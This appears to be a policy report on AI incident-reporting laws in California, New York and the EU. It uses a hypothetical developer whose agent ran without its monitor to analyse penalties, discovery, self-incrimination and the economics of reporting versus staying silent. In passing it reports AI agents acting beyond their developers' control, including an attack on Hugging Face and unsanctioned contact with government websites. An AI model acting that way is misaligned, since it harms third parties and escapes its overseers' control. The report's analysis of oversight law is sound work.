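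*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and empowering government to verify their claims. Comparing an incident report with a framework is a form of verification, so some people would say that this is how the law should work. The Carnegie report also argues that California will need to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. The two aims conflict if the first developer to send a full report is sued as a result, because other developers' lawyers will read the complaint and may advise them to report less.

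### How large the penalties can be

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither state defines how to count violations, and the method of counting makes a large difference for Larkfield.

| Way of counting seventeen days without the monitor | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $1 million |
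| One violation per day | $17 million | $49 million |

The first row is more likely, at least in New York. The legislature wrote "for each day" into the act to set a daily fine for a missing disclosure statement, but did not do so in section 1427. An attorney general could still try to split the lapse into separate violations in other ways, for instance by treating the failure to notice the missing monitor as a breach of another commitment in the framework.

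New York can punish Larkfield even though nobody there was hurt. Section 1425 limits the act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If New Yorkers can use Larkfield's model, the act covers it, and Larkfield has to report every critical safety incident involving the model, including the one in Sacramento. The same failure can therefore lead to a penalty in each state.

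Only large frontier developers face these penalties, so a start-up that has trained a frontier model on investors' money could hide an incident without risking them. A state attorney general could still sue it under older laws. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and judges have some freedom in counting these violations too. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. Larkfield's incident report could serve as evidence in either case.

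### What the public-records exemptions cover

California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act, and New York exempts them from its freedom-of-information law (article six of the Public Officers Law). A newspaper that asks for Larkfield's report can therefore expect a refusal.

CalMatters (2025) reported that SB 53's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found it unclear what consequences companies' reports would have once they reached the emergency office. Because the reports are secret, outsiders might never find out if officials there ignored a serious one.

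In New York, a report stays exempt after the office sends it to another governmental entity, but the state legislature cannot change other governments' records laws. If the office sent the report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply, and Larkfield would have to rely on that law's exceptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information. California's exemption doesn't mention copies, but it attaches to the report rather than to the office that holds it, so it probably protects a copy held by another California agency.

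New York's legislature seems to have made a drafting mistake as well. Its exemption for internal-use assessments covers those submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. California's exemption, which New York evidently copied, correctly refers to section 22757.12, the section O'Melveny also cites for that duty. A journalist could argue that New York's summaries are not exempt until the office passes them to someone else. A judge would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but Larkfield should mark its summaries as confidential and also claim trade secret protection.

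An exemption limits what an agency has to give the public, but it does not keep the report out of court. A *privilege* lets someone refuse to hand over evidence in a lawsuit, and the reporting sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not create one for incident reports. California's Public Records Act also expressly preserves the rights of parties to a lawsuit to obtain documents from each other.

### The injured caller's lawsuit

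Suppose the caller in Sacramento sues Larkfield in a California court. During discovery, before the trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Even without special knowledge of AI law, her lawyers can ask for every communication between Larkfield and any government agency about the events of 20 March, and Larkfield will have to produce the report.

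Her lawyers could also subpoena the Office of Emergency Services. The office might resist successfully, because California lets public agencies claim a privilege over information they received in confidence if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. That privilege belongs to the agency and does not protect Larkfield's own copy.

A request for communications with *any* agency also covers the reports that Larkfield sent to the AI Office in Brussels. Article 78's confidentiality rules bind only officials, and American discovery is generally broader than European procedure. Larkfield could argue that the court should give weight to European confidentiality, but an American judge would have little reason to do so for a document that Larkfield wrote itself. The European reports are more valuable to the plaintiff because they contain a root-cause analysis and any near misses, which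 the state forms don't cover. Even if Larkfield's lawyers kept the California report to one page, the plaintiff could still get the longer European one.

The caller in Ghent could also seek the California report through an American court. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets federal courts order a company within their jurisdiction to produce documents for use in a foreign case.

Larkfield can ask the judge for a protective order barring the caller's lawyers from showing the report to the press, though any parts they quote at trial may become public. Its own lawyers' private advice about whether and how to report should remain privileged. But if Larkfield attaches its lawyers' internal investigation to the report, it will probably lose the privilege for that document. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to let McKesson HBOC share such material with federal authorities and then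 withhold it from private plaintiffs.

#### Larkfield's own words at trial

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. Larkfield's report would be hearsay, but there is an exception for a party's own statements when the other side offers them. Section 1220 of California's Evidence Code contains this exception, and section 1222 extends it to statements by people the party authorized to speak, such as whoever signed the report. New York's courts follow a similar rule. The caller's lawyer can therefore read the sentence about the monitor to the jury.

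The exception applies only when the report is used against Larkfield. If the report also says something that helps Larkfield, such as that the ambulance service had too few crews that evening, Larkfield generally can't offer the report as proof of that and would have to call a witness. It could use the report to show that it filed on time, since that does not depend on whether the contents are true. Lawyers who add excuses to an incident report therefore gain much less at trial than they might expect.

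The jury doesn't have to accept the report's account. If Larkfield's first report blamed a software update, an engineer can testify that this was an early guess and that Larkfield amended the report once it knew better. The caller's lawyer will then ask why the company was so sure in March. Larkfield could answer more easily if it had described the cause as uncertain in the first report.

California also excludes evidence of later repairs when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. If Larkfield reports that a single employee can no longer switch off the monitor, it has some basis for keeping that sentence from the jury. But the state's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, in which a plaintiff must show that a product was defective but not that its maker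 was careless. Whether an AI agent counts as a product for this purpose is unsettled. If it does, the caller could bring such a claim and use the sentence as evidence.

#### What she can sue for

Even if Larkfield had filed late or not at all, the caller couldn't sue it for that alone. National Law Review's article notes that SB 53 gives private people no right to sue over noncompliance, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. Section 1427 of New York's act expressly rules out private lawsuits for violations.

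Section 1424 of New York's act preserves every right and remedy that people have under other laws, and the caller can likewise bring an ordinary negligence claim in California. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and thereby caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. This presumption can apply even if the statute doesn't allow private lawsuits. The caller could argue that it applies here because Larkfield violated SB 53 when it failed to follow its framework. Larkfield would reply that the legislature wrote the law to prevent disasters with more than fifty victims, not a single delayed ambulance. Larkfield's reply looks stronger, but no court has decided the question.

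Even if she loses that argument, she can use the framework as ordinary evidence. A jury could conclude from Larkfield's published promise that the company knew what reasonable care required.

New York's clause on blaming another "person, entity, or factor" would help Larkfield only a little. It doesn't establish that the accusation is true or make it a defense. It also wouldn't protect Larkfield from a penalty for breaking the framework, because the attorney general doesn't have to prove harm in such a case.

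Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore cannot rely on the breadth of the word "factor" to blame the model itself. To explain why the incident was reportable, Larkfield has to write that it lost control of its agent. The caller can quote that statement against Larkfield in the lawsuit, and Larkfield cannot respond that the agent acted on its own, though it may still dispute causation.

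### Which protections the states offer

California and New York provide a confidentiality rule but none of the other four protections. Neither state's law has a non-admission clause. Both tie the penalty to the severity of the violation and offer no mitigation credit, whereas EU officials must consider whether a company notified its own infringement. An attorney general can always settle for a small sum with a company that came forward, and a judge can set a penalty far below the maximum, but Larkfield has no right to either.

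The acts do not restrict the use of a report as evidence or bar derivative use, so the attorney general could read the report and then subpoena the monitor's logs. Larkfield has no legal ground for objecting that its own report prompted the subpoena, unless the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination provides one.

### Enforcement so far

No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 had become public by November 2026, almost eleven months after the act took effect. New York's act was not yet in force. There is no public sign that California's emergency office has passed an incident report to the attorney general, but the confidentiality rule could keep such a transfer hidden from the public.

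In February, Bonta was building an AI accountability program and investigating xAI over sexualized images made with its chatbot, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September he called the scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office", according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. So far he has relied on general laws, as in his November lawsuit against OpenAI. The release about the subpoena refers to compliance with "California laws" and does not mention SB 53.

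The emergency office has made it harder for the attorney general to win an SB 53 case over a failure to report an incident similar to the Hugging Face attack. Its official testified in August that the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting, and a spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This reading does not bind the attorney general, but a developer he sued would quote it to the judge and would have a good argument that it had followed the view of the office that receives the reports. He would not face this problem if he sued a developer for breaking its own framework, because he would not have to show that the incident was reportable.

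Federal action could also remove these penalties. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has opposed several federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so a developer should keep reporting unless Congress or a court removes the duty.

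## Whether a company or its staff can refuse to incriminate themselves

In the United States, Larkfield has no right against self-incrimination that would let it leave the monitor out of its reports. In the EU, it may refuse to confess to a breach, but it has to supply the facts that prove one. Its employees have stronger rights in both places, though these cover what officials make them say and not what Larkfield writes about them. No court appears to have applied these rules to an incident report under an AI law, so lawyers have to argue from cases about oil spills, car crashes, price-fixing and insider dealing.

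### Companies in the United States

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". Since 1964 this has bound the states as well as the federal government. But the Supreme Court decided in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot claim this privilege. Hale, a company officer, had tried to claim it for his company after receiving a subpoena for its papers. The Court reasoned that a corporation is "a creature of the State", so the state may inspect its books. Governments don't create labor unions, so when the Court extended the rule to them in 1944, it reasoned instead that the privilege belongs to individuals and protects their private papers.

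The U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988) shows how little a company's size matters. Randy Braswell ran a business under his own name before moving it into two corporations that he controlled completely. His wife and mother were directors but had no say in the business. When a grand jury demanded the corporations' records, Braswell argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. He lost by five votes to four because he had incorporated; as a sole proprietor, he could have tried to prove his claim. Lower courts apply the same rule to limited liability companies, according to a Justice Department brief (2019), so Larkfield cannot escape it by choosing another legal form.

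Larkfield therefore cannot cite the Fifth Amendment as a reason to omit the monitor from a state report. If the attorney general reads the report and then demands the logs, the company cannot object on that ground.

### Compulsory reports by individuals

Individuals do have the privilege, but it yields to many reporting duties. The Supreme Court has developed several tests for deciding when it yields, and they matter to anyone at Larkfield who has to write or sign a document.

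The closest American precedent for an AI incident report is *United States v. Ward* (1980). L. O. Ward ran an oil-drilling business in Oklahoma under his own name. In March 1975 oil escaped from one of his pits and reached a creek. Federal law required him to report the spill, so he told the Environmental Protection Agency and later sent it a fuller written account. The agency forwarded that account to the Coast Guard, which fined him $500. Larkfield's New York report could likewise pass from the office that receives it to the official who seeks penalties.

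Ward argued that the government had forced him to give evidence against himself. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his argument because the fine was a civil penalty and the privilege concerns criminal cases. To decide whether the fine was civil, the Court asked whether Congress had meant it to be, and then whether it was so punitive that it was really criminal. Only "the clearest proof" would show that it was that punitive.

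SB 53 and the RAISE Act both describe their penalties as civil, so a court would probably treat them the way the Supreme Court treated Ward's fine. A lawyer could point to two differences. The Court compared Ward's fine to damages, and the money went into a fund for cleaning up spills, whereas a $1 million penalty for breaking a published promise looks more like punishment. Federal law also barred prosecutors from using Ward's report, or evidence they found through it, in most criminal cases against him. The two state acts contain no such bar, so an individual who faced a real threat of prosecution could argue that Ward lost partly because he had this protection.

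#### Records that the law requires

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to keep sales records under wartime price controls, and prosecutors used them to convict him of breaking those controls. The Court allowed this because the law required the records for a legitimate regulatory purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Grosso v. United States* (1968) later reduced the *Shapiro* rule to three conditions:

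- the government's purpose is essentially regulatory
- the records are of a kind that the person has customarily kept
- the records have "public aspects" that make them comparable to public documents

Larkfield's activity logs meet the first two conditions quite easily, since any developer keeps logs. So does the "postmortem" that software engineers normally write after an outage. An incident report fits less well, because Larkfield would not write one unless the law required it. The third condition is vague. The Court held in *Grosso* that the government's wanting information does not make it public, and a state that promises to keep incident reports confidential isn't treating them much like public documents. The rule applies regardless of which government requires the records, and a federal appeals court applied it to records kept under state law in a decision available on Justia.

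Grosso won his case. He took bets illegally, and a tax law required him to file a monthly form describing his gambling business. The tax authority passed such forms to prosecutors, and the U.S. Supreme Court counted that against the scheme. Similarly, New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general. But the Court called gamblers "inherently suspect of criminal activities", whereas training an AI model is legal.

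#### The hit-and-run case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Byers* (1971) bears more directly on reports written after an accident. Byers overtook another car illegally, caused a crash and drove off without leaving his name, which was a separate offense in California. He argued that leaving his name would have incriminated him. Four justices thought the privilege did not apply, because the duty covered all drivers, had a regulatory purpose and created no "substantial hazards of self-incrimination". Four others dissented.

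Justice Harlan, who cast the deciding vote, accepted that Byers had faced a real risk of incriminating himself but upheld the law after weighing the government's purpose, its need for people to report themselves, and how much they had to disclose. The first two factors favor AI incident reporting, because the receiving offices want to warn people and usually nobody outside the developer has the logs. The third is harder to satisfy because the developer has to explain why the event meets a legal definition, whereas California drivers had to give only a name and address and the state still had to prove everything else. Harlan warned that a state could use very detailed forms to extract confessions under cover of regulation, so he said courts must look at the level of detail.

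Someone relying on Harlan's opinion would do better to object to that one item than to file nothing. In a 1927 case, a bootlegger claimed that the privilege excused him from filing a tax return because his income was illegal. The Court replied that he could have objected to particular questions on the form but still had to file it.

Since Larkfield is a company, only its staff could use these arguments. An employee who succeeds with one protects only themselves, and Larkfield must still file the report.

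### Companies in the European Union

EU courts give companies a limited right against self-incrimination that American courts deny them. It comes from competition law, where the Commission investigates cartels and fines their members, much as it now investigates and fines providers of AI models. In *Orkem* and *Solvay*, two cases about requests for information in a price-fixing investigation, the European Court of Justice (1989) held that companies have no general right to refuse to give evidence against themselves. But it also held that the Commission may not make a company give answers that could amount to admitting an infringement that the Commission has to prove.

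One request in Orkem's case crossed this line. The Commission had demanded details of every step or "concerted measure" the companies had considered to support their price initiatives, according to the case summary *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*. By answering, a company would have admitted acting together with competitors.

The Court of First Instance's *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001) shows, within a single questionnaire, the line between questions a company must answer and those it may refuse. The Commission suspected European and Japanese steel tube makers of running a cartel. It asked Mannesmann, a German producer, for the dates and places of meetings since 1984, the names of those who attended, their travel documents, and copies of invitations and minutes. For meetings with no surviving documents, it asked the company to describe their purpose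 and the decisions taken. Mannesmann refused to answer, and the Commission ordered it to do so under threat of a daily fine.

The court held that companies must supply facts and existing documents, even if the Commission can use them as evidence. But Mannesmann did not have to describe the purpose of the meetings, because it could hardly do so without admitting to a cartel. The Commission had accepted that it could not question companies about the "intention, aim or purpose" of their conduct. The court added that a company can still argue later that the facts it supplied mean something different from what the Commission thinks.

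### Is a root-cause analysis a fact or an admission?

The code of practice and the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems both require a root cause analysis, but neither covers cases where an honest analysis amounts to a confession. The *Orkem* test is whether an answer admits something that the authority would otherwise have to prove.

| Statement about Larkfield's incident | Likely classification | Reason |
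|---|---|---|
| The monitor was off from 3 to 20 March | Fact | The logs show it |
| The monitor would have stopped the agent | Probably fact | It concerns how the system works, and the authority still has to prove that the law required the monitor |
| In January the agent closed two genuine calls | Fact | It is an event with a date |
| Larkfield knew the risk and accepted it | Probably admission | The authority has to prove intent or negligence before it can fine a model provider |
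| The risk assessment was inadequate | Probably admission | Adequacy is close to the legal question itself |

Larkfield must therefore provide most of the analysis, including the sentence about the monitor that it would most like to omit. The right mainly protects the company from having to judge its own conduct. The item it is least clearly required to answer on either form is therefore the template's question about whether the risk assessment is "still adequate". Larkfield could respond by listing what it has changed in the assessment since 20 March, which gives officials the useful information without saying whether the assessment is adequate.

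A question about why someone switched off the monitor is more difficult. The true answer, "to test response times", is fairly harmless. But if the engineer had switched it off because a manager wanted to save computing costs, the answer would reveal the company's motive, and the Commission conceded in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* that it could not demand that. Investigators of technical accidents, however, need to know why people did things. A court might let the AI Office ask about the purpose of a technical action even if it would not let the Commission ask about the purpose of a secret meeting, because a maintenance test isn't unlawful by its nature.

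The Commission could also dispute whether the rule applies to incident reports. *Orkem* and the later cases concern questions that officials send to a company they already suspect, whereas Larkfield writes its first report before anyone has accused it. Larkfield could reply that this makes no difference, because it risks a fine for not answering whether the demand comes in a letter or from a standing legal requirement. Larkfield's argument seems better, but no EU court has decided the point for AI reports.

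The Commission has a stronger objection in the case of the code of practice. In its 2004 *Dalmine* judgment, which Lexploria reproduces, the same court recognized a right to silence only where the company must answer or face a penalty. The AI Act itself requires providers of general-purpose models to report "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The requirement for a root-cause analysis comes from the code, which Larkfield chose to sign. The Commission could therefore argue that Larkfield confessed voluntarily. Larkfield would answer that the code is the Commission's preferred way of meeting a compulsory duty.

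*Dalmine* also affects how to answer the AI Office's follow-up questions. A company is free to ignore a simple request about an AI system, so if it answers one, it probably can't complain later that the office forced it to make an admission. Model providers must answer, so they should be able to rely on *Orkem* in their replies.

The right is awkward to use. Mannesmann answered some questions, refused four, waited for a formal decision and then challenged it in court. With an incident report there is no decision to challenge, because the duty comes straight from the AI Act. Larkfield would have to leave out the disputed item, state that it was doing so and why, and wait for the AI Office to react. If it left the item out without saying so, the report would just look incomplete.

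### Individuals in the European Union

Natural persons have a broader right, which comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had questioned Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, about an illegal scheme to support the company's share price, and refusing to answer would have been an offense. Prosecutors read the transcripts to the jury at his trial, and the Strasbourg court found the trial unfair. It held that the right covers more than confessions, because prosecutors can also use neutral or self-serving answers against a defendant, for example to show that he contradicted himself. The right does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents that the police find in a search.

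EU law adopted a similar rule for individuals much later. In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a man whom Italy's financial regulator had fined €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for repeatedly postponing a hearing and then declining to answer questions when he attended. Lonardo's *The Veiled Irreverence of the Italian Constitutional Court* describes this as the first case in which the court had to decide whether individuals have a right to silence in administrative proceedings that can end in a criminal penalty. The court's earlier cases had concerned companies.

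The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that people under investigation for insider dealing may stay silent when their answers might establish criminal liability or liability for an offense with administrative sanctions "of a criminal nature", according to its press release *Natural persons who are subject to an administrative investigation for insider dealing* (2021). Unlike companies under *Orkem*, they may also withhold plain facts that prosecutors could use. They may not refuse to attend a hearing or use delaying tactics.

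### Three employees

Three people involved in Larkfield's report face different risks. Marta switched off the monitor on 3 March. Owen, another engineer, writes the root-cause analysis. Ruth, the chief safety officer, signs the reports.

#### Marta, who switched off the monitor

Neither state act lets the attorney general fine Marta for the missing monitor, because the penalties apply to the developer. Her main legal risk is the Belgian offense of careless injury. California has no general crime of injuring a person through ordinary carelessness. If the caller in Sacramento had died, a prosecutor might have considered an involuntary manslaughter charge, but would have had to prove something much worse than an oversight.

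If Belgian investigators question Marta, she can refuse even to say when she turned the monitor off, since that fact could help convict her. California's attorney general, however, can order her to testify, and she can claim the Fifth Amendment only if she has reason to fear prosecution in the United States. The Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that fear of a foreign prosecution is not enough. Marta could therefore have to answer the same questions under oath in California.

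She also can't stop Larkfield from reporting what she did. The company's report is not her statement, so her right to silence does not cover it. At an American criminal trial she could object that she can't cross-examine the report, and a prosecutor would normally have to call a witness from Larkfield or prove the facts from the logs. An authority could still use the report as a lead. Even if it leaves out her name, as Larkfield's does, the authority can ask the company who was on duty.

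#### Owen, who writes the analysis

Owen asks Marta for an interview to find out what happened. The Fifth Amendment restrains governments, not employers, and Larkfield may dismiss her if she refuses. That could change if officials were directing the investigation. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge in New York found that prosecutors had in effect outsourced their investigation to Deutsche Bank and its lawyers. The bank's interviews with a trader, who risked losing his job if he refused, therefore counted as government compulsion. The trader did not benefit, because the judge also found that prosecutors had not used his statements against him.

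A statute that gives a company 72 hours to report an incident puts pressure on it to question its staff, but much less than prosecutors do when they tell it whom to interview and when. A court would probably not treat Owen's interview with Marta as one conducted by the state. If the AI Office or New York's office later asks Larkfield to put specific questions to her, her lawyer should keep a copy of the request, since it would be her best evidence of government compulsion.

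Owen's legal risk is small as long as he writes down what he finds. His drafts and messages belong to Larkfield, and under *Braswell* he cannot withhold them from a subpoena by claiming that they incriminate him. The drafts would matter most if his first version blamed the missing monitor and the filed version didn't.

#### Ruth, who signs

In *Braswell*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee must hand over a company's existing records even if they incriminate him. It treated testifying about the records differently, relying on *Curcio v. United States* (1957), in which a union official had refused to tell a grand jury where the union's books were. The Court held in *Curcio* that a record-keeper cannot be forced "to condemn himself by his own oral testimony".

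A signed incident report falls between the two. Ruth signs for Larkfield, as Braswell would have handed over records for his corporations, but the report is a new statement rather than an existing record. If she had personally approved running the agent without the monitor and feared prosecution for it, she would have a good argument that the state could not make her sign. Larkfield would still have to file the report, using another signatory who could learn the facts from the logs.

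If Ruth signs, *Braswell* gives her some protection. The government conceded in that case that it could not tell a jury which individual had delivered the records, because the delivery was the corporation's act. The jury could still learn that the corporation had produced the records, and could infer from a defendant's senior position that he knew their contents. Ruth is in a weaker position than Braswell was, because her name is on the report.

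An officer who conceals an incident usually takes a much greater risk. In 2016 hackers stole the data of tens of millions of Uber users. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's data security. Prosecutors did not charge him with causing the breach, but in 2022 a federal jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation.

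### What lawyers can keep confidential

Companies usually ask lawyers to run an investigation like Owen's, partly because communications between lawyer and client are privileged. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this privilege to a drug company whose general counsel had questioned employees around the world about payments to foreign officials, so the tax authority could not obtain their answers. But the Court protected only the communications. If an employee tells a lawyer that she switched off the monitor, that fact does not become secret, and Larkfield must still report whatever the law requires, however it learned it.

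The privilege also belongs to the company, so Larkfield could hand Marta's interview to the attorney general without asking her. For this reason, American company lawyers normally begin such interviews by warning employees that they represent only the company. If Marta has any reason to fear prosecution, she needs her own lawyer before Owen's interview.

A duty to report can weaken the legal protection for a company's own investigation. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, its law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate the causes. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Capital One had also given copies to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. Larkfield's root-cause analysis is even harder to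 protect, because the code of practice requires one. Lawyers can direct the work, but they can hardly claim that it exists because of expected litigation.

EU privilege is also narrower in whose advice it covers. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may read a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers in competition investigations. Only communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) qualify for privilege. No court has decided whether these limits apply to AI Office investigations, but the Commission would probably say they do. If they apply, privilege would not protect the emails of Larkfield's general counsel or the memo from its San Francisco law firm in an EU inspection.

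Larkfield can deal with most of this by keeping two sets of documents. Owen's team would write a plain factual chronology as the source for all the reports, and assume that everyone will eventually read it. Independent lawyers, at least one of them qualified in the EU, would separately advise on whether the facts amount to a breach. The separation fails if the chronology includes the lawyers' opinions, or if Larkfield sends the advice to its engineers.

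A company can also lose privilege through its own defense. Suppose Larkfield files in New York on 27 March, two days late, and argues that its lawyers had advised that the event was not reportable. Relying on that advice would normally waive the privilege that protects it. The attorney general could then read what Larkfield told its lawyers between 22 and 25 March, including what it said about the monitor.

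## Reporting compared with silence: a worked calculation

Larkfield has a legal duty to report, and its directors may not weigh that duty against the cost. Some companies will do the sum anyway, and legislators need to know how it comes out. A rough version uses five quantities:

- *U*, the penalty for the underlying violation, here leaving the monitor off
- *N*, the penalty for not reporting
- *q*, the chance that Larkfield has to pay *U* after it reports
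- *p*, the chance that officials find out if Larkfield stays silent, in which case it pays both *U* and *N*
- *m*, the mitigation credit, as a share of *U*

If Larkfield reports, it pays *qU*(1 − *m*) on average. If it stays silent, it pays *p*(*U* + *N*) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

*p*(*U* + *N*) > *qU*(1 − *m*)

Dividing both sides by *U* + *N* gives the threshold for *p*. A company that cares only about penalties reports if *p* is above the threshold and keeps quiet if it is below.

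### Illustration 1: state law

Let *U* and *N* each be $1 million, the maximum penalty per violation in California and for a first violation in New York. Nobody has enforced either act over a filed report, so setting *q* at 0.5 is a guess. Reporting then costs $500,000 on average, and silence costs *p* × $2 million. Reporting is therefore cheaper if *p*, the chance that officials find out, is above 0.25. If *p* is 0.1, silence costs $200,000 on average, $300,000 less than reporting.

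### Illustration 2: the EU

Let *U* be €200 million, *N* €50 million and *q* 0.6. Under the 3% ceiling, a fine of €200 million requires a turnover of at least about €6.7 billion, so this provider is much bigger than Larkfield. Without credit, reporting costs €120 million on average, and the threshold is 120/250, or 0.48. Credit of 20% lowers the cost to €96 million and the threshold to 0.384.

Suppose that the law instead barred officials from using the report as evidence, and that this cut *q* to 0.2 because they would have to prove the case by other means. Reporting would cost €40 million even without the credit, and the threshold would be 0.16. In this example the use restriction lowers the threshold much more than the credit does, but only because of the assumed fall in *q*. If officials could easily rebuild the case from Larkfield's logs, *q* might fall only to 0.5, and the threshold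 would be 0.4.

### Varying the inputs

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as in the two illustrations, with no credit unless the row gives some.

| Change | State threshold | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Officials always penalize a reporter (*q* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Officials rarely penalize a reporter (*q* = 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 20% credit | 0.20 | 0.384 |
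| *N* three times as large | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| No penalty for silence (*N* = 0) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The last row describes a developer whose event falls outside the legal definitions. It has no duty to report, so volunteering the facts adds the risk of *U* without avoiding any *N*. California's emergency office put the Hugging Face attack in this group. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake.

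The penalties affect the threshold only through the ratio of *N* to *U*, so Larkfield's would still be 0.48 with a *U* of €48 million and an *N* of €12 million. With the ratio of Ireland's two fines on Meta (€240 million for the design, €11 million for the reporting gaps) and a *q* of 0.6, the threshold is 0.57. An authority that fines underlying violations heavily and reporting violations lightly gives companies a reason to keep quiet, even if each fine seems fair on its own.

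The calculation also assumes that discovery always leads to a penalty. If California's attorney general sued in only 80% of the cases he discovered, the chance of discovery in the first illustration would have to exceed 31%, not 25%.

### Kaplow and Shavell's analysis

The comparison comes from the economics of law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) models people who can gain from a harmful act. An authority examines each person with probability *p*, and anyone it catches pays a sanction *s*. Risk-neutral people commit the act if their gain is at least *ps*, the expected sanction.

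Kaplow and Shavell then let offenders confess, pay a smaller sanction *r* and avoid examination. An offender confesses if *r* is no more than *ps*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, offenders expect to pay the same whether or not they confess, so the same people commit the harmful act as before, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess.

Suppose there are 1,000 companies, 200 of which have broken a rule, and each examination costs $50,000. An authority that examines one company in ten spends $5 million. If the 200 offenders confess, it examines one in ten of the other 800 and spends $4 million. The authority has to keep up the threat of examination, because nobody would confess without it.

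They found that reporting has a second advantage when people dislike risk, because an offender who confesses pays a known amount, while one who stays silent may pay nothing or a great deal.

Since *r* must equal *ps*, the reduction is *s*(1 − *p*), so an offender with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught needs a 90% reduction in the full sanction. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that the reduction should be larger the less evidence the police have when the offender confesses. They also thought that actual reductions were often too small to make people come forward.

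For Larkfield, *s* corresponds to *U* + *N*, and *r* to *qU*(1 − *m*). The next table gives the mitigation credit at which reporting costs no more than silence in the two illustrations.

| Chance that officials find out | State | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 60% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 58% |
| 30% | None | 38% |

None of the laws guarantees a fixed credit, and a 20% discount like the one British Airways received would be too small in every EU row.

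AI incident reporting also lacks two features of Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, in which an offender who confesses pays a fixed sum and the authority then leaves them alone. Larkfield's board cannot know whether its report will bring no penalty or the maximum, and an AI authority is likely to respond to a report by asking for logs. Reporting therefore offers little of the certainty that made confession attractive in their analysis.

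#### Whether protection weakens deterrence

A company deciding whether to spend money on monitoring will consider which would be cheaper after an incident, reporting it or staying silent. This lets us test the common objection that protecting those who report lets offenders escape punishment.

In the EU illustration, if officials have a 48% chance of finding out, reporting and silence both cost the company €120 million on average without a use restriction. With the restriction, the company reports and expects to pay only €40 million, so it has much less reason to keep its monitor running. If the chance is 20%, the company stays silent without the restriction and expects to pay €50 million. With the restriction, it reports and expects to pay €40 million, so the authority gives up €10 million of deterrence in exchange for a report it would not otherwise have received. Below 16%, the company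 stays silent with or without the restriction.

The objection is therefore right about incidents that officials would probably discover, but weak for those they probably wouldn't. A legislator could account for this by protecting a report only if the authority did not already know of the incident.

### How an unreported incident comes to light

The comparison depends on *p*, which nobody knows. Several 2026 cases show how outsiders learn of incidents, but *p* can't be estimated from them because nobody can count the incidents that stayed secret.

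| Event | Who spoke first | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 16 July | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |
| Agents' use of a German wiki | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Agents' contact with US government websites | OpenAI, in September, after reviewing its models' past behavior | Its own disclosure |
| Test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 | Cohere, another AI developer, in October | No public response in the coverage |

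#### Victims and customers

The victim of an AI incident can learn of it before the developer does. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. A company in that position cannot keep the incident secret by staying silent, because the victim already knows about it.

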